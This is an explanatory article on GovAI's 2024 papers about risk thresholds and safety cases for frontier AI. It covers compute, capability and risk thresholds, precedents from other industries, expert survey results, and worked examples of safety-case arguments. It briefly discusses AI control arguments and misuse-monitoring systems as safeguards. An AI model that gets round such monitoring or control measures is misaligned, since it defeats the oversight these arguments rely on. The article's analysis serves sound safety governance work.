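# The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2024 papers on risk thresholds and safety cases for frontier AI

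## What the two papers propose

In 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published two papers on how a company should decide whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to build or release. Both concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. A company developing such systems must repeatedly decide whether to start a training run and whether to release the result. Going ahead means accepting some level of risk, much of it to people outside the company, even if the company never writes that level down.

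In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (June 2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung asked how much risk is acceptable and in what terms a company should state the limit. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues asked how a developer should argue that a particular system stays within such a limit, and who should check the argument.

GovAI is a non-profit research organisation. Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became independent in 2021, according to GovAI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung worked on both papers. GovAI's staff page now lists Schuett as Jonas Freund.

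### The promise made at Seoul

The first paper came out a few weeks after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, publicly promised to set risk thresholds. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework, which is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company mitigated them, and the company had to explain how it had arrived at those thresholds. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

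That promise is strong, but it leaves a large gap because the signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other risk factors. The only other condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while using thresholds that nobody could compare.

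Governments were no more precise. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that this includes agreeing when model *capabilities* could pose severe risks. Risk and capabilities are different quantities, and much of the first paper is an attempt to distinguish them.

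### Compute, capability and risk

In both papers, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk in those terms. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X by at most Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified. This template limits marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds to a stated baseline, whereas Buhl and colleagues' example limits the overall chance that the system causes the event.

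A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set by a company in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has a typical one for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "high" level if, for example, it can find valuable flaws in well-defended software and build working demonstrations of the attack without human help. The definition doesn't include a probability or an amount of damage. A tester gives the model the task and sees whether it succeeds.

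A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risks", and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶.

| Threshold | What it measures | How closely it tracks harm | How reliably anyone can measure it | Job in the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
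| Compute | Operations used in training | Loosely: a stand-in for ability, which is itself a stand-in for risk | Very; outsiders can check it | First filter |
| Capability | What the model can do under test | Better, but blind to users and defences | Moderately; tests can miss abilities | Main trigger for safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Directly | Poorly, for now | Ideal standard, still immature |

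The table's two middle columns run in opposite directions. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but nobody can tell from that figure what the finished model will be able to do, since better data and algorithms let a company get the same ability from less compute. One respondent to a public consultation on thresholds called compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same view in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), where it describes compute thresholds as at best an initial filter. It also says that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but are hard to implement.

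### Why ability is only a stand-in for risk

Suppose a model can guide someone who has taken an introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon, which is roughly what OpenAI's framework counts as "high" in that field. One company gives the model to forty vetted vaccine laboratories and logs every query. A second company has an identical model and posts the weights (the trained parameters, which are all anyone needs to run it) for anyone to download. The two models score the same on every capability test, but the second is plainly more likely to be used in an attack.

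Access is one part of the gap between ability and risk. Intent is another, because the likelihood of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out and would actually try, which no test of the model can measure. Risk also depends on society's defences. If every firm that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, and if vaccines arrived quickly, the same assistance from the same model would lead to fewer deaths. Defences change over time, so a capability threshold that was about right when a company chose it can become too lax or too strict even if the model stays the same.

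The Seoul text already asks companies to weigh the deployment context and the efficacy of their mitigations along with the model's capabilities. But imprecise labels can easily obscure the difference between capability and risk. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI sorted models by "risk level", with four levels from low to critical. It defined each level mainly by what a model can do, so the lines between them are capability thresholds. OpenAI did define catastrophic risk by its severity (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of many people), but it didn't specify a likelihood, which a risk threshold also needs.

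OpenAI did account for some of the missing context indirectly. The company scored each model before and after mitigations, and would deploy only a model whose score after mitigations was "medium" or lower. It allowed that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, so access could affect the score. OpenAI considered the number of would-be attackers and the strength of outside defences only in its written rationale for each level, and it called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

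### What the first paper recommends

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions primarily on the capability thresholds. They reason that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They think risk thresholds should arguably play an increasingly direct role if estimates of AI risk improve. They also hold that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

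A risk threshold is useful even if a company doesn't base decisions on it directly, because a capability threshold alone doesn't explain why it was set where it was. A company might draw its line at a model that can help a biology student, a complete novice, or only an expert. Each choice implies a view about how much harm is tolerable. Unless the company states that view, outsiders can't dispute it or the reasoning that led from it to the capability threshold.

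If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, though, it is odd to recommend using them to set the capability threshold that will decide it. The best reply seems to be that a company can set its thresholds well before any particular launch, with time to consult outsiders and leave a margin for error, and that a test result at launch is harder to explain away than a new probability estimate. This justifies the order of the steps but does not improve the underlying estimate, and any error in that estimate carries over into the threshold.

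Experts give the scheme qualified support. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 of 379 invited experts on 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. They report average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2.

The respondents' views on compute were close to the first paper's. They agreed that compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and agreed less strongly that such thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). They also agreed that capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs additional mitigations (1.21).

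Respondents supported using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22) much more than using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), which is the approach the paper favours. They were evenly split on making a risk threshold a strict rule for deployment (0.00). They seem to have wanted companies to consider risk estimates when deciding whether to deploy, without being bound by them.

The survey offers less support than one might expect for the claim that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risks. Respondents agreed that the limits of existing model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21). They agreed to almost the same degree that the lack of reliable estimation methods does the same for risk thresholds (1.23). The scores do not refute the paper, since respondents could agree that both problems exist without judging them equally bad. They do suggest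 that the advice to "primarily rely on capability thresholds" favors an option that is itself unreliable, even if less so than risk thresholds.

The survey respondents' ease with the first paper's vocabulary is weak evidence that the vocabulary is right, because the questionnaire supplied definitions that draw on that paper, and Schuett, the survey's lead author, is also an author of both papers. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool.

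Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (an average of 0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). Company practice looks much like the private-sector position. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review of companies' published policies, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerances, and the thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Companies have widely adopted capability thresholds but have mostly not defined the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them.

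### From a limit to an argument

Once a threshold of any type is set, someone still has to show that a given system is on the right side of it. The second paper takes up this problem. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. In those industries, a developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, a reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers then read it.

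A developer's safety framework and its safety cases both address severe risk, but the framework covers the whole company, while each safety case covers a single system in the setting where people will use it. The framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the thresholds, and the measures the company will take at each threshold. Four companies had published frameworks when Buhl and colleagues wrote, and the Seoul signatories had promised theirs by the next summit.

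Buhl and colleagues say that a developer making a safety case must justify its framework as well as follow it, by explaining why a system that satisfies the framework avoids unacceptable risk. If the framework sets a capability threshold for cyberattacks and a new model falls below it, the developer must still explain why models below that threshold are safe enough to release in the chosen way. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

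This requirement is what ties the two papers together. Every safety case needs an objective, the statement that the rest of the document sets out to establish, and a typical objective is a risk threshold. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model whose objective is the limit of one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 deaths. Under that objective they place an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. Under the argument come specific capability limits, and under those come the test results. Risk sits at the top, capability in the middle and measurement at the bottom, which is the first paper's recommendation in the form of a document. (They stress that the sketch is an illustration and make no claim that such a case would be sound.)

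Early safety cases may have to do without a direct measure of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that some will use a broad objective in words, such as "does not pose unacceptable risk", and that others will use capability thresholds as a substitute. It favours moving towards direct measures as methods improve, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* does for company decisions.

Capability thresholds can substitute for risk thresholds only until a model crosses them. While models stay below a company's capability thresholds, the developer can argue that they lack dangerous capabilities and may never need to quantify risk. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and the capability threshold doesn't help determine how good they need to be. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed (1.13) that it remains unclear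 which mitigations would be adequate for which level of capability. To argue that its safeguards are adequate, a developer needs a stated limit on risk, which most companies have yet to write.

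## Setting a risk threshold and deriving capability thresholds

A company setting a risk threshold would first have to define what the number measures. "One in a million" means little unless the company specifies the event, the period, the place, and whether the figure covers the total risk or only the risk the AI system adds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues work through these choices with examples from industries that faced them decades ago. The company would then choose the number and work out which model capabilities would push the risk above it.

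### What the limit covers

A threshold can cover every death an AI system might cause or only some, such as deaths from biological attacks. A narrower threshold has to be stricter, because each kind of harm is only part of the total. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later switched to a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the 90 in a million that the separate limits added up to. If an AI company set separate limits for twenty attack scenarios and copied each one from an industry's single overall limit, it would be accepting twenty times that industry's risk.

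The period over which risk is counted matters for the same reason. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, though that would exclude a group that needs several years to build a biological weapon. US nuclear rules also set geographic limits. The limit on risk to individuals covers people within 1 mile of the plant, and the limit on risk to society covers people within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so their thresholds may have to cover the whole world.

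Setting a risk threshold also involves deciding which harms count as caused by the model. At a minimum, the harm must not have happened without the model. That test alone includes a huge number of cases where the model's contribution was trivial, so a threshold might cover only direct effects. It would then count an attack by someone using the model, but not the hardship of a worker whose job the model took over.

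The hardest choice is the baseline for measuring risk. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so it makes sense to limit only the marginal risk, the amount the system adds. Koessler and colleagues want that amount stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But the company still has to decide whether to measure it against a world without AI, the world with today's AI systems, or a world that also includes the systems its rivals will probably release next.

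The last option is dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI, and any one of three planned models would raise it to 5 in 10,000. Each company expects the other two to release their models. An attacker refused by one company would use another's model, so each company calculates that its own model adds no risk. All three companies release their models, each of which would meet any limit on marginal risk, and the chance of an attack is now five times what it was.

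Several companies' policies already contain such reasoning. According to the SaferAI review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

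This reasoning is partly self-serving, but it has some merit. If a rival's model is already public and nobody can recall it, holding back a similar one may prevent very little harm. Fixing the baseline at a past date would stop the drift, but it would also hold a company responsible for harm it could not have prevented. Koessler and colleagues point out the problem but ask only that the baseline be clearly defined. That seems too weak, because a clearly defined baseline can still include the risk from other companies' recklessness.

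### How low to set it

Regulators have used three methods to set risk thresholds. Some look at revealed preferences, the risks people already accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Some look at comparable industries, as US nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. A few, mainly in shipping, do a systematic cost-benefit analysis. But most seem to have copied limits already in use elsewhere.

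Copying has produced agreement on the risk to a single person, where one death in a million per year is a common limit. It has produced nothing of the kind for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite these limits for an event that kills 1,000 people, from a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues (2020) at Sandia National Laboratories in the US:

| Activity | Unacceptable, per year | Acceptable, per year |
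|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The two countries differ by a factor of 100,000 in both columns, so a company can find a respectable precedent for a very wide range of limits. Some of the difference may come from scope, since a limit on one site should be stricter than a limit on a whole activity. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case, one in ten million for an event with 1,000 deaths, would be acceptable under the British figures but 100 times too high under the Swiss ones.

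Precedents from older industries may also be a poor fit. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK AI Security Institute brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI developers. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* records participants' concerns that frontier systems keep changing, have little accident history, and have too many uses for anyone to estimate their risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair reply to the point about novelty, but it doesn't address the breadth of uses, because a reactor had one main use.

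Many industries use two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to do anything further. In the UK nuclear industry, the limits for the death of a member of the public are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. An AI company whose risk estimate fell between its two limits would have to buy a better misuse filter if the filter would cut the risk substantially at moderate cost. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

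The two-limit scheme also lets regulators account for mitigation costs without loosening the upper limit, because under ALARP those costs affect how far below it a company must go. Benefits are harder to account for. Greater benefits justify a looser limit, and maritime regulators have tried to quantify this. They took aviation as a model of good safety, estimated its benefits from company revenues, and derived the amount of benefit needed to outweigh one death. The same method would miss many of AI's potential benefits, since a scientific advance may never add to the developer's revenue. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary anyway, because no other industry offers benefits like those of AI.

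The third trade-off concerns error. If a limit is too strict, society loses a useful product, and if it is too lax, people die. Koessler and colleagues advise a margin of safety that grows as the harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further and becomes stricter faster than the death toll rises. Its limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² per year:

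| Deaths | N | Limit per year | Average deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

If the rule divided by N, the last column would stay constant, and one accident with 1,000 deaths would weigh the same as a hundred accidents with 10. Dividing by N² makes the large accident count for more. (The paper calls the decline exponential, but it is inverse-square: ten times the deaths always means a limit one hundred times lower.)

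The rule is hard to apply to the large-scale harms that worry people about AI. For an event that kills a million people, it would set a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a quadrillion. No method of estimating AI risk could distinguish a system that met this limit from one that exceeded it by a factor of a thousand.

### From the limit to a capability threshold

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a company needs a risk model, which describes the steps by which an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. Ideally it would cover every pathway, but Koessler and colleagues accept that early risk models will cover only a few key scenarios. The company then looks for the capability level at which the estimated harm would exceed the risk threshold.

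All the numbers in the following example are invented. A company decides that its model may add at most 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) per year to the probability of a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that someone attempts such an attack once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. For numbers this small,

added probability per year ≈ attempts per year × rise in the success rate.

The model may therefore raise the success rate by at most 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻³, or 0.1 percentage points.

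No test measures that rise directly, so the company divides an attack into five steps. It assumes that an unaided beginner has a 20% chance of completing each step and must complete all five, which gives a success rate of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If the model raises the chance on one step to 60%, the overall rate triples to 0.096%, a rise of 0.064 percentage points, which is within the limit. If it raises two steps to 60%, the rate reaches 0.288%, a rise of 0.256 points, which exceeds the limit. A model therefore needs extra safeguards once it can take beginners from 20% to 60% on any two of the five steps, a capability threshold that testers can check.

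The number of attempts is hard to estimate. Suppose the company can say only that it is between one a century and one a year.

| Attempts per year | Permitted rise in success rate | Steps the model may lift to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 point | Three |
| 0.1 | 0.1 points | One |
| 1 | 0.01 points | None |

The same limit and test results support anything from a very permissive capability threshold to one that a model would cross by helping with a single step. This is a generous case, since it treats the five steps as independent and assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack. Companies are also badly placed to narrow the range. They know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack and how competent they are.

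Participants in the Paris discussion raised the same difficulty of translating between risk and capability. The OECD's account links uncertainty about risk modelling to the different ways developers set their thresholds.

### Informing a decision without determining it

This uncertainty is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now rather than determine them. They apply this both to choosing capability thresholds and to deciding whether to release a model. A company would weigh its risk estimate alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards in case one fails.

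Crossing a risk threshold could still have consequences. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. Or it might have to run further in-depth evaluations, perhaps with outside testers. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported this sort of response. The statement that companies should scrutinise a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49 on the scale from −2 to +2, the third-highest score of all 98 statements.

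Respondents' neutrality on strict decision rules (0.00) is hard to interpret. The statement they saw said such rules are a mistake *because* current risk estimates are unreliable, so someone who opposed strict rules for another reason could have disagreed with it.

The word "inform" can also become a loophole. Koessler and colleagues allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its estimates show permits too much risk, if the capabilities bring substantial benefits. But they also say that benefits should be taken into account when setting the risk threshold. Letting the company raise them again after the estimates exceed that threshold counts them twice. Koessler and colleagues also allow a company to keep the capability threshold if it has good reason to distrust the estimate, which is more defensible. In both cases, much depends on whether someone outside the management team learns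 of the decision and can object.

### The incentive to guess low

The best argument for a risk threshold is that a company sets it before the model is ready to release. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If it wrote down a limit a year earlier, it has to either respect that limit or visibly break it.

But the comparison also depends on the risk estimate, and once the threshold is fixed, a company that wants a different result has an incentive to change the estimate. In the example above, a company that wanted to release a model that lifts three steps could assume that attempts happen once a century and get under the threshold without falsifying any test. Nobody could prove the assumption wrong, and the calculation would look rigorous. Survey respondents agreed strongly that companies may downplay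 risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44), and even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check companies' estimates, and perhaps produce their own. They also suggest using more assessors, with more varied backgrounds and some from outside the company, and giving each assessor only one part of the problem. One person would estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, and neither would know which estimate would allow the product to launch. This should improve the estimates for individual steps, but it doesn't help much with the structure of the risk model, because someone still has to choose the steps, combine the answers and estimate the number of attempts. An independent estimate from a regulator with access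 to intelligence would address more of the problem, though it would take a lot of expertise and effort.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, so its developers can't foresee all its effects or bear responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law already handle this by requiring more than causation for liability, and that regulators can likewise specify which effects count. They think the case for a threshold is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer to hold accountable instead. This answers the objection about responsibility but does less to answer the one about foresight, because narrowing the list of harms doesn't reveal the pathways that nobody has thought of.

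### Who should choose

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators, rather than companies, to set risk thresholds, but they want companies to define their own until regulators act. Their reason is that most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in a company's decisions and no share in its profits. A regulator has more legitimacy to accept a risk on those people's behalf and less to gain from accepting a large one.

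At a November 2024 meeting that the OECD (2025) summarised, some experts distinguished how much risk society should tolerate, which is a value judgement, from how much risk a system poses, which is an empirical matter. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk to tolerate. The two questions are harder to separate in practice, because an estimator who must choose between 0.01 and 1 attempt a year also has to decide how cautious to be.

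The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that companies should not decide alone, but they did not want to hand the job to governments either:

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
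| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The fourth row is awkward for the paper because what it advises for now is fairly close to the approach described there. Some of the disagreement probably came from the word "solely" in the survey's statement, and respondents might have looked more favorably on a company that consulted outsiders before setting its own limit.

Respondents had a clear view about who should not be in charge, but no settled view about what the limit should look like. They gave similar, lukewarm support to choosing the level by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and none to using revealed preferences (−0.02). They backed an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and ALARP in between (0.90), yet were neutral on having two tiers of risk thresholds (0.02), which is hard to reconcile with the other three answers. Almost a third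 (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, even as ranges.

### What companies have written down

None of the twelve companies in the SaferAI review states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some state the severity. xAI refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI has added a figure of thousands of casualties to the economic figure from its 2023 framework. Neither says what probability of such an event it would accept. Meta describes catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk and has the highest score for setting a tolerance, 22%. No company documents a process for choosing a risk tolerance. The review covers only published frameworks, so companies may have internal limits, but outsiders cannot use unpublished limits to check whether a company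 kept to them.

The risk models also lack detail. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company publishes probabilities for them. Ten of the twelve companies score 10% or less on tracking changes in risk from outside the AI model, such as the abilities of would-be attackers. Changing these quantities moved the capability threshold a long way in the invented example.

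Researchers have been working on better methods. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events through conditional probabilities, so new evidence about one step changes the estimate for the whole chain. Ziosi and colleagues cite other recent proposals for quantitative risk tiers and scenario-based modelling, but still list risk criteria "meaningfully tied to harms" as an open problem.

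More estimation methods do not necessarily produce more reliable estimates. Showing that the estimates had improved would require comparing forecasts with what happened. That may be feasible for common cybercrime, where incidents are frequent enough to count. For a mass-casualty attack that people attempt once a decade or once a century, the comparison would take far longer than any model stays in use.

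## Writing a safety case

The four parts of a safety case are scope, objective, argument and evidence. Buhl and colleagues illustrate each part with their sketch of a case for an imaginary AI assistant. It makes sense to write the parts in that order, because a developer can't argue that a system is safe without first saying which system it is, who will use it, and how safe it has to be.

### Scope and objective

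The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. The assistant in the sketch has a trillion parameters, and its developer trained it with 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with a free online account can use it through the developer's servers, where a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. If the developer later published the weights, it would need a new case because nobody would be monitoring the copies.

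The scope also limits how much the system may change. Models often improve after release, as people find better prompts and build software, called scaffolding, that lets the models use tools and work through long tasks. The developer in the sketch allows for a year of such gains and for further training that uses roughly 10% of the original computation. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

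An assistant that anyone can use for anything is very hard to assess, because no developer can examine every use. Buhl and colleagues think developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the scope wide, and society also has a reason to want a wide scope if the uses are beneficial.

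The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, it is the limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. An objective can also be a comparison. Developers of self-driving cars often aim to show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, but a general-purpose assistant has no obvious counterpart.

### Argument and evidence

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The sketch uses an inability argument, which rests on the claim that the assistant doesn't cross any of several capability red lines. The evidence consists of a report on how the company identified risks, a consultation with named experts on where to draw the red lines, evaluation results, a report from external red-teamers (people who try to misuse the system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the assistant's capabilities.

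The experts support where the red lines are placed, the evaluations and red-teamers support the claim that the assistant is below them, and the forecast supports the claim that it will stay below them. But as described, none of this evidence includes a probability, so a reader could accept all of it and still not know whether the yearly risk was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵.

The requirement to justify the safety framework matters because compliance shows only that the company followed its own rules. Suppose a framework has red lines for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for chemical weapons. A model could pass every test and still help someone carry out a chemical attack. A developer who had to show that staying within the red lines would keep deaths below the limit would be more likely to notice the gap. Safety cases spread in energy, petrochemicals and transport for a similar reason. After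 accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that design rules didn't encourage companies to assess safety comprehensively.

Google has adopted only part of this idea. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability thresholds, and requires a safety case only when a model reaches a "critical capability level". Google says it sets those levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need. This analysis begins to justify accepting the risk of models below those levels, but Google doesn't require anyone to defend it again for each model.

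In *Safety Cases*, Buhl and colleagues use four kinds of argument from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). An inability argument is that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that the system couldn't do so given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave as its developer intends. A deference argument is that credible AI advisors have judged the system safe.

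### Breaking down one claim

A month after the GovAI paper, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. They stated the objective in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because linking test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that current methods lack. They then followed one claim down to something a tester could check:

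| Claim | Claims or evidence beneath it |
|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose such a risk |
| Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | The model can't enable even the easiest harmful scenarios |
| It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | It scores below set marks on two groups of tests, for finding flaws and for exploiting them |
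| It scores below those marks | Test results, and evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities |

Each step depends on a further claim that the breakdown is complete or that the substitution is fair. The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which someone looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. They are easy to grade, but they can stand in for a real attack only if doing well on them predicts success in one and the pass marks match what real beginners and apprentices could do. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set the marks by experiment, but note that study volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers.

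The template lists "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One is that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly. Writing this next to the claim it could undermine helps critics dispute a specific point and the developer fix it, perhaps by having outsiders choose the tasks.

The branch for novel attacks is weaker. Developers can't test a model on kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so they promise to monitor for them, revise the case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of the inability argument therefore depends on how fast the company can respond, rather than on what the model is unable to do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could arrive faster than the response and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Withdrawal also won't work if the model's weights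 are public.

The template also measures only whether a model makes an attacker more skilled. Suppose an experienced criminal could use the model to attack a hundred firms in the time it used to take to attack five. The model would pass because the criminal would be no more skilled, even though the expected damage might be twenty times higher. Goemans and colleagues leave the scale and frequency of attacks to future research.

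### The cost of a 1% doubt

The claims in the template are binary, as Goemans and colleagues also point out. If the evidence supports a claim, the argument proceeds as though it were certainly true. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying those probabilities up to the top-level claim, but the result is discouraging for the sketch's objective of 10⁻⁷.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 99% sure of a key premise, such as that the tests reveal everything dangerous the assistant can do. If the premise is true, assume the risk is zero. If it is false, assume the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻³. Then

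yearly risk = (0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁵.

That one doubt contributes a hundred times what the objective allows, even though the assistant is perfectly safe in the other 99% of cases. To reduce the contribution to 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of the premise, which would leave no room for doubt about any other premise. It's hard to see how anyone could be that confident in tests that researchers have used for only a few years.

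Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state their confidence in each claim and in the conclusion. A developer could therefore report two separate figures, a risk below 10⁻⁷ and 99% confidence in that claim. A board that looked only at the first figure could approve a system whose overall expected risk was a hundred times the limit, because the public is exposed to the risk whether or not the premise is true.

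The calculation also suggests an easier remedy than near-certainty, which is to rely on other safeguards as well. If these cut the risk in the bad case from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, a 1% doubt would contribute exactly 10⁻⁷. The sketch already includes one such safeguard, the AI system that monitors for misuse. The inability argument doesn't rely on this system, because the argument has to hold without safeguards, but the system would still be running if the argument turned out to be wrong. A case that relied on both would be much stronger, provided that whatever made the inability argument wrong didn't also make the monitoring fail.

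The other option is a looser objective. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the deployment period. If that period were a year, the same 1% doubt would account for only a hundredth of the limit. Developers could plausibly gather evidence for such a limit, but it is 10,000 times looser than the one in the sketch, and the public might well reject it.

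### When models become capable

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to work only temporarily, since models would eventually cross the red lines if capabilities kept advancing. The methods for making the other kinds of argument were untested, and mistakes would matter more by the time anyone needed those methods. Clymer and colleagues also expected developers to move from inability arguments to control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

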